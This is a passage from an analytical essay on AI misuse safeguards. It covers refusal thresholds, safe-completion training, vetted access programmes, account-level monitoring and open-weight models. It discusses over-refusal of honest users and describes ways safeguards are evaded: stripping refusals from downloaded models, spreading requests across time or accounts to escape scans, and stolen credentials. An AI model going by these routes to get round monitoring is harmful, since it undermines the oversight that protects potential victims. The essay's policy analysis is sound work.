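A company can make a sensible decision without knowing which users are malicious. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *B* the benefit of the answer to an honest user, and *H* the harm that the answer adds if the user is malicious. If a refusal counts as zero, the average value of answering is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. The company should refuse when this is negative, which happens when:

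*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose *B* is 1 and *H* is 10,000. The threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 per cent. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a likelihood ratio of 20, *p* is about 1 in 5,001, or 0.02 per cent, so the company should refuse, even though it will turn away about 5,000 honest users for each malicious one. If it answered 5,001 such requests, the honest users would gain a total of 5,000 and the malicious one would do 10,000 in harm.

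With a likelihood ratio of 1, *p* stays at 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 requests, the benefit is 99,999 and the harm is 10,000, so the company should answer even though it expects one of those users to do serious harm. The benefit and harm are equal when the ratio is about 10.

In this example, premise 5 is true because the company can't tell what any user intends. The company can still choose the better policy, but it will make mistakes either way, by refusing thousands of honest people or by helping an occasional malicious one.

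The size of the harm often matters more than the wording. If *H* is only 10, the threshold is 1 in 11, and a refusal would be justified only if the wording had a ratio of about 10,000. If *H* is a million, the threshold is about 1 in a million, which is below the base rate, so the company should refuse even an unsuspicious request. Anthropic reasons roughly this way when it refuses requests from some honest biologists.

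Only the uplift counts, so *B* and *H* are both smaller if a library book contains most of the same information. If both fall by 90 per cent, the threshold stays the same, although the stakes are lower. But a poisoner may be more willing to search the library than a nurse with a patient waiting, so *H* may fall proportionally more than *B*. If *B* falls to 0.5 and *H* to 1,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,001, and the company should answer the request it refused before.

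All these values are invented, and a real company could easily be wrong about *H* by a factor of 10 or more. The calculation also assumes that users don't react to the policy. If malicious users can get the same answer by rewording the request, the refusals stop only the careless ones, and honest people who happen to use the suspicious wording still get no answer.

### Purposes spread over many requests

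So far the company has judged one request at a time. Suppose that over a week a man asks a chatbot what his father's heart medicine does, when care homes admit visitors, and how long it takes to settle a will. None of these questions is suspicious on its own, but together they might worry someone.

This idea is known in American secrecy law as the "mosaic theory", under which the government can withhold a harmless fact because an enemy might combine it with others. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who wrote about the theory in 2005, as saying that pieces of information with little or no use individually "can take on added significance" in combination. The US government relied on the theory more often after the 11 September 2001 attacks. One court accepted it as a reason to withhold information about hundreds of people the government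 had detained, and another accepted it as a reason to close immigration hearings to the press and public.

By Bayes' rule, several questions together can justify a refusal when one alone would not. Suppose each of the man's three questions has a likelihood ratio of 3. One question makes *p* about 1 in 33,000, which is below the earlier threshold of 1 in 10,001. If the questions are independent within each group, all three together have a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and make *p* about 1 in 3,700, which is above the threshold. The company should then refuse the third question, although it would have answered the same question from someone who had not asked the first two.

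But the questions are not independent. A son whose father is dying might well ask all three. The company has to compare how often malicious and honest users ask the whole set, and that ratio may be much closer to 3 than to 27. If it multiplies the separate ratios instead, it will suspect many honest users in the same situation as the son.

Jaffer (2010) says in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reports Pozen's view that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse. An official can claim that almost any fact might complete some picture, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the other pieces. A company that refused harmless questions because of an unexplained "pattern" would be equally hard to challenge.

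The mosaic theory therefore counts both for and against premise 5. A long history can reveal a purpose that no single request does, as the Moscow account did. But it can also suggest a purpose the user doesn't have, and a user who spreads requests over several accounts or companies may leave no single history to read.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI has tried to make the user's purpose matter less to how its models respond. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to refuse makes it depend too heavily on the intent a request seems to express. They give two requests for the same technical information, one of which sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused that one and answered the other in full.

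One proposal is to train the model to produce "safe completions", which are as helpful as possible within the limits of a written safety policy. In the first of two training stages, a model reads a request together with the policy for its subject and chooses one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without practical details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The developers discard any unsafe results and train the new model on the rest without showing it the policy.

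In the second stage, other models score each answer for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. Suppose someone asks the pharmacy assistant how much of a medicine would be fatal. The scores might look like this:

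| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General information with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Signs of an overdose and when to call for help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The third answer scores highest whether the user is a worried parent or a poisoner. OpenAI also changed its policy on crime to fit this approach. It now judges a request by whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than by whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For instance, a model may now describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give detailed guidance.

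Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users to compare two pairs of models. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second pair were o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained on safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 points when it was malicious. The experimental safe-completion model was safer than its counterpart when intent was unclear and about as safe when intent was malicious.

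They also used 620 requests related to dangerous biology, some of them harmless. Of the answers that broke the policy, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's and 42.7 per cent of o3's could cause moderate or high harm. These figures show that GPT-5 Thinking's failures were milder than o3's, but they don't measure how often either model failed.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is hard to interpret because GPT-5 is more capable and differs in many other ways. The experimental pair is better evidence, and it showed a small gain in safety and a clearer one in helpfulness. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30 per cent.

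Part of that benefit may come from how OpenAI defined helpfulness. Its automated grader gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4, the lowest score, but could give a refusal with safety advice a 2. A model trained to add such advice would therefore score higher even if some users found the advice useless. OpenAI also ran the study on its own models, mostly with an AI grader. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

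The method still takes intent into account. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. This is sensible, because such a statement is one of the few kinds of text that users who intend harm are far more likely to write than other users are.

Partial answers also change the refusal calculation. Suppose a general answer is worth 0.6 to an honest user and adds only 100 in harm. For 5,001 requests with a likelihood ratio of 20, the general answer is best, at 3,000 − 100 = 2,900, compared with 0 for a refusal and −5,000 for a full answer. But for 100,000 requests with a ratio of 1, a full answer is worth about 90,000 and the general answer only about 59,900. A company that always gave the general answer would needlessly give honest users less help, so it still has to estimate how likely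 malice is.

General answers are also less useful to professionals, such as the locksmith in the earlier table, who need the detail that OpenAI's training removes. Checking the answer can't prevent misuse when the answer is harmless in itself, as with the phishing email, or when several harmless answers add up to a harmful plan. GAO's investigators got usable information from ChatGPT months after OpenAI introduced this training with GPT-5, although their tests can't show how a version without it would have performed.

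Other researchers want to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### What refusals cost honest users

The refusal calculation counted a refusal as zero, as though the honest user had never asked, which leaves out how it feels to be refused. Anscombe wrote in a later essay, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is "an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed". A nurse whom the assistant treats as a possible poisoner has some reason to be offended, even if the odds justified the refusal.

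If the insult harms an honest user as much as missing the answer does, each wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm. Refusing 5,001 requests with a likelihood ratio of 20 then does 5,000 units of harm to the 5,000 honest users. Answering them produces 5,000 units of benefit and 10,000 of harm, also a net loss of 5,000, so the two choices are equally bad. A polite refusal with an explanation could be less insulting, which is another reason to prefer it to a bare one.

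*B* is also an average, which makes emergencies easy to overlook. If one honest user in 1,000 is a parent whose child has just swallowed something, and the answer is worth 2,000 to that parent, the average benefit rises from 1 to about 3. The refusal threshold becomes about 1 in 3,300, so the company should answer the request with a ratio of 20 after all.

Toxicologists, locksmiths and security testers are wrongly refused more often than people in other jobs because they ask about dangerous things every day. These refusals can also harm others. If a chatbot won't help a tester find a weakness in a hospital's computers, the hospital may remain vulnerable. People who write in a second language may use a suspicious phrase by accident. Honest users usually don't know that certain phrases lead to refusals, whereas malicious users can learn to avoid them.

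### The privacy cost of knowing more

A company could make fewer mistakes about what users intend if it kept their conversations, linked them together, and found out who the users are and where they work. A toxicologist with a long history of ordinary toxicology questions would then get her answer, and the company might notice a poisoner's pattern of questions sooner.

The mosaic theory also explains why this is a serious intrusion. Just Security argues that if harmless facts can add up to reveal a government's secrets, they can add up to reveal a person's life. In one case it describes, the police had tracked a man's car by GPS for almost a month, and an appeals court thought this could give them a full picture of his life. In another, a judge said that the phone records the government was collecting in bulk could show "an entire mosaic" of a person. The constitutional protection in those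 cases limits the government, and a chatbot company is a private business, but people tell chatbots things that no phone record contains.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to keep and link the histories of 99,999 honest users for each malicious one, including their questions about illness, debt and divorce. Some honest users might stop asking such questions, which would be another loss of *B* that nobody records. Thieves could steal the histories, governments could demand them, and the company's own staff could misuse them.

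The company could use the refusal threshold to limit the intrusion. Where *H* is small, knowing more about a user would rarely change the decision, so the company has little reason to collect the information. It could ask for proof of identity or keep long histories only for the few subjects where one wrong answer could do enormous harm. Most people would never ask about those subjects, and the toxicologist could decide whether the answer was worth giving up some of her privacy.

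## Controls on access, accounts and targets

AI companies already refuse computer security testers less often if the testers identify themselves. A toxicologist could give up some privacy in the same way to get a full answer. Companies can also monitor an account's activity over several weeks instead of judging each message alone. Neither method works on a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. The remaining option is then to protect whatever the misuser wants to attack.

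### Access by identity

OpenAI started a programme for security workers in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) admitted that restrictions meant to stop intruders had also hindered honest work. By April, OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies this by arguing that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, a view similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

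The programme is now called Daybreak. On its help pages, OpenAI describes two levels above the standard one:

| Access | Who can apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody needs to | Ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to some models made for security work |

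An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks a government ID. The applicant must then sign in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a thief who has only the password can't use the account. Organisations have a separate review and may have to describe their planned work. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until someone turns them on.

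OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it still blocks verified users from stealing passwords, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems. The company also says it trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetting therefore mostly controlled access to abilities that the ordinary model already had.

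Anthropic does this more openly. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the current versions since September 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to share the model's intelligence more widely. A customer who got past those safeguards would have most of what Mythos offers without being vetted. The arrangement therefore restricts people outside the trusted group only as well as Fable's filters and trained refusals work.

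Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose legitimate work sets off its filters (*Claude Security is now in public beta*).

An identity check shows that a real adult is behind an account, and a hardware key shows that whoever signs in has a particular device, but neither shows what the person will do next. A security tester can prove her name and her employer, but the AI provider also needs to know which server she is testing and whether its owner has agreed. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about both. For now, it makes users agree to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, but a dishonest user can also agree to that.

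The promise is more credible, though, when the company can identify the person making it. Someone who breaks it can then lose their account or job, and possibly go to prison. That risk may deter some people who would have lied to a chatbot anonymously, without anyone having to judge their intentions.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a more permissive model and 10 of them are malicious. The checks turn away nine of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the honest ones. One malicious person and about 9,490 honest people get access, and about 500 honest people miss out. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how much harm the malicious person can do with the model and how much the 9,490 honest people can repair.

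The checks can also fail. OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that it found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Verified accounts are also a target for theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, on top of Daybreak Red, and only allows requests from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key should be useless from anywhere else.

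These controls leave out some honest people. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and applicants who fail the identity check can't find out exactly what went wrong. In April OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. By November its criteria included an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, which is hard to judge objectively and probably favours established firms. An independent researcher in an unsupported country will get the standard refusals even if she is as honest and skilled as the staff of a large bank.

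### Watching an account over time

A verified customer can still misuse the tool, so companies also look for patterns across an account, like the one in the Moscow procurement manager's requests. Finding them requires keeping earlier requests, but many banks and other regulated firms wanted zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company analyses each request and answer and then discards them.

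In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping business customers' requests and answers for 30 days. In a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that regulated firms understood the security argument but couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

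Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works like this:

1. The customer keeps the requests and answers for 30 days in its own cloud storage, locked with its own encryption keys.
2. Automated software scans this material for patterns across many requests, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, signs of a stolen account, or an agent doing things its user never intended.
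3. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. This gives the type of harm and the identification numbers of the conversations, but none of their text.
4. The customer's staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

According to Metz, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's scanning software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the conversations. Abdullahi says in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and has seven calendar days to respond.

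Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that the system stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. It is not entirely clear how the staff do read them. Perhaps they use the identification numbers to find the same conversations in the company's other logs.

It makes sense for the customer to do the review when the customer is the victim. If a bank has a thief using its account or an employee planning a fraud, it has good reason to find out. Its security staff also know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether anyone asked for a test of the payroll system.

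But it makes much less sense when the customer is causing the harm. The studio behind the fake dating profiles would have received the reports about itself. Anthropic would have seen an alert and then the studio's explanation, which it could not have checked against the conversations. Limiting the system to eligible organisations lowers this risk, since a large regulated bank is less likely than an unknown app studio to be a front for fraud. Some risk remains, because a department of a respectable company can also do harm that its managers want to hide.

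Timing is another weakness. GAO's investigators got usable attack plans in less than 12 hours, so seven days is a long time to wait for a reply about such plans. The scans supplement the filters that still check each request as it arrives. Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic has not said how much history a scan covers. A patient user could spread out a project so that few of its requests fell within the same scan, though this would at least turn a project of days into one of months.

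The scans probably also cover less than Anthropic could examine when it held all the data. The company had argued that it needed to compare data across accounts as well as over time. If each customer's conversations stay in that customer's storage, a pattern spread over several customers would show up only in the alerts, which contain no text. Even for a single customer, the arrangement that customers asked for leaves out files they upload separately, the results of jobs they run in bulk, and the session data of agents that Anthropic manages for them, according to Abdullahi. Someone may still monitor this material in another way. The beta is too new to have produced public figures on how much misuse it catches or how many of its alerts are false.

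#### Whose privacy it protects

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards protects the customer's secrets from Anthropic better than the June policy did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't train its models on them.

The employees who type the requests may be worse off than under zero data retention. Their conversations are now stored for 30 days, and an alert can lead their employer to investigate them. Someone who asks the office chatbot about a medical problem might mind this more than having a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation.

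Courts can also order the disclosure of stored conversations. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, by the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), mentions an order that required OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with The New York Times. Moving the logs to the customer would change who receives such an order, while not keeping them would leave nothing to disclose.

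Individual subscribers get none of these choices. The June change made no difference to them because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses whose data Anthropic still holds can get some reassurance from a log of each time its staff view their content. But Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that this log leaves out automated processing, including by safety classifiers.

OpenAI is trying to keep even less customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI began testing the system with customers in August. By November, organisations had to set it up before they could use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention, so OpenAI combines vetting with monitoring for that model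 rather than relying on either alone.

Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide requests from itself while its models process them. Customers would want proof that the computer handling their requests was running the promised software. Some systems can provide such proof, but Rescorla says that most commercial ones can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, which is a particular concern when the customer doesn't own it.

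### Models that nobody can recall

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Rescorla says it is fairly easy to undo the trained refusals of current models with little loss of ability, and that altered copies of popular models are already widely available. Because a company can't withdraw downloaded copies or fix them as it could a hosted model, refusals that hold today may still be removed next year if someone finds a better method.

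In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their products, published the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the researchers tested 162 models with 627 questions that a terrorist would need answered to carry out an attack. They ranked 134 of the models. Only two passed, both from Anthropic. Forty-one models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information, on subjects including planning an attack and making weapons.

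In one test, 24 models gave a complete answer to a user who said they were a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm. It is unclear from LBC's wording whether that is out of the 162 models tested (15 per cent), the 134 ranked (18 per cent) or the 41 that had given several usable answers (59 per cent).

Even a word list could probably have caught such a declaration. The models that answered had either lost their safeguards or never had good ones. The benchmark therefore adds little support for premise 5, that nobody can reliably read a user's purpose from text and account data. It shows that even when the purpose is obvious, someone still has to build and maintain a safeguard that acts on it.

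The worst results came from open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, often within days of release. According to LBC, two open-weight models refused questions about radicalising people, but altered copies answered them. This comparison is more informative than the overall ranking because the original and the copy have much the same knowledge and differ mainly in their refusals. A self-described National Socialist had also given one altered model a persona and was charging for access, so his customers didn't need to know how to remove a safeguard or run a model themselves.

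LBC's headline finding is that three in five models would answer questions about planning a mass-casualty attack. That share does not account for how many people use each model, so an altered copy with 50 users counts as much as a chatbot with 500 million. If Tech Against Terrorism had included another 100 altered copies, the share would have risen without any change in the models most people use. A complete answer may also be wrong, and neither the benchmark nor GAO's tests measure uplift.

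Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test before release how hard a model's safeguards are to remove, to exclude known terrorist content from the training data, and to give new open-weight models to accredited users first for independent testing. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports filtering training data to keep out specific facts, though their filtered models could still use knowledge that someone supplied. Early access for testers would be useful, but developers can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, even if the testers missed something.

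#### The case for releasing them anyway

The permanence that worries Tech Against Terrorism also benefits honest users. Once they have downloaded a model, they can keep using it unchanged even if a company closes their account, raises its prices, changes how its own model answers or leaves their country. The researcher whom Daybreak excludes because of where she lives can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in a hospital's software.

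Privacy is another argument for open-weight models. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records, scans or alerts to anyone. Rescorla considers locally run models somewhat safer for this reason, although a model from an untrustworthy developer could still behave maliciously. He thinks trustworthy developers need to offer both hosted and open-weight models. If they stopped releasing open-weight models, people who needed to run a model locally would have to get one from somebody else.

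Much safety research depends on open weights too. Aziz and colleagues could measure how models represent harmful requests in Amharic because they had access to the models' internal activity, which the makers of closed models don't normally offer to outsiders.

The risk an open release adds also depends on what is already available. If five similar models are online, a sixth helps a misuser very little. The case for holding a model back is much stronger if it is the first to reach a new level of ability in hacking or biology.

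Open models have tended to lag behind closed ones. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leading closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. He adds that some measurements show recent open-weight models competing with the leaders on certain tasks. The gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller than the gap on a general index.

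If the delay is similar, restricting a new hacking ability to vetted users keeps it from everyone else for roughly six to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have expected something like this. When it launched its programme in February 2026, it wrote that many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and that it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

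### Whether stopping the determined is the right test

Rescorla concludes that it is not practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI models. He thinks safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, and that attackers and defenders will probably keep outdoing each other, at least in the near future. Even if defenders won, attackers could move to open-weight models, which are already good enough for many harmful purposes. He therefore wants policy makers to concentrate on what happens after misuse, when they can still limit the damage.

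His own account also gives the best reason to keep safeguards despite this. Attackers who have to use open-weight models must provide their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. That takes money and time, and many people who would type a harmful question into a chatbot won't bother. Most of the people described in Anthropic's September report had presumably heard of open-weight models, yet they used Claude and risked losing their accounts.

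The value of that kind of deterrence depends on who does the damage. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model. Its safeguards make 900 of them give up, another 80 give up because setting up an open-weight model is too much trouble, and 20 carry on. If each of the 1,000 would have done the same amount of harm, the safeguards have prevented 98 per cent of it.

Now suppose the 900 would have done one unit each, the 80 would have done 10 each, and the 20 who carry on do 1,000 each. The total is 900 + 800 + 20,000 = 21,700 units. The safeguards stop the same people as before but prevent only 1,700 units, or about 8 per cent.

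Fake sexual images are probably closer to the first case, because many people without much skill can make them and each victim suffers. Break-ins at well-defended companies are closer to the second. Biological misuse is harder to place. An expert could do the most damage but may need the model least, while a novice needs help with nearly every step. This is a reason to have safeguards aimed at novices, like Anthropic's biological filter, even if an expert could get round them.

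The deterrent is also getting weaker. Rescorla expects well-funded attackers who know little about AI to be able to exploit open-weight models, and the man selling an altered chatbot had made misuse much cheaper still. If such services become common and reliable, many of the 980 people who gave up in the example will no longer need to give up.

### Defending the target

A server patched against a known attack is protected from it whether the attacker used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Its defenders only need to stop the attack, so they don't have to work out what anyone intended. Target defences therefore avoid the problem in premise 5, and they work equally well against attackers who have no account with any AI company.

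An email provider is in a similar position with phishing, because its scanner has evidence that the model's filter lacks. The scanner can inspect the attachment, check whether the message really came from the sender's address it shows, and check whether thousands of other people have received the same message. It still produces false positives and false negatives.

DNA suppliers can also make misuse harder. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy pieces of DNA, even if a chatbot has explained every step. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But the comparison may miss a new design, and, as with safeguards on models, someone refused by one company may find another that doesn't check.

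In computing, the main defence is to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. AI helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI is changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Suppose a hospital installs updates every 30 days, and attackers need 20 days to learn how to use a newly published flaw. The hospital is exposed for at most 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital could be exposed for up to 29 days. To get back to 10, it would have to install updates every 11 days.

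OpenAI describes several defences that defenders can combine while they wait for a repair. Network companies can block likely routes of attack, monitoring software can check for signs of a break-in, and other programs can stop developers from building the faulty code into new products. OpenAI said in April that, by its own count, its Codex Security tool had contributed to repairing more than 3,000 serious flaws. Nobody can tell whether defenders or attackers gained more without knowing how many serious flaws remain and how many flaws attackers have found with similar tools. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

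Verified access is meant to give defenders a head start. If comparable open models arrive six months later, a hospital's software supplier has about that long to find the worst flaws in its products using a better model than most attackers have. The head start is wasted if the supplier isn't in the programme or the hospital doesn't install the fixes.

This also moves the work from a few rich AI companies to many targets. A large bank can pay for a security team, but a village clinic or a small charity may have nobody who knows that an update is due. Governments and software suppliers could help, for instance by automating updates.

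Patching software can't protect some targets, such as the people who fell for the fake dating profiles. Rescorla says that much AI-generated content can't be reliably detected, and that existing detectors of sexual images of children are imperfect. To counter disinformation, he suggests better ways for honest publishers to prove where their material came from. This would help readers who check, but not someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because they may already know it is fake.
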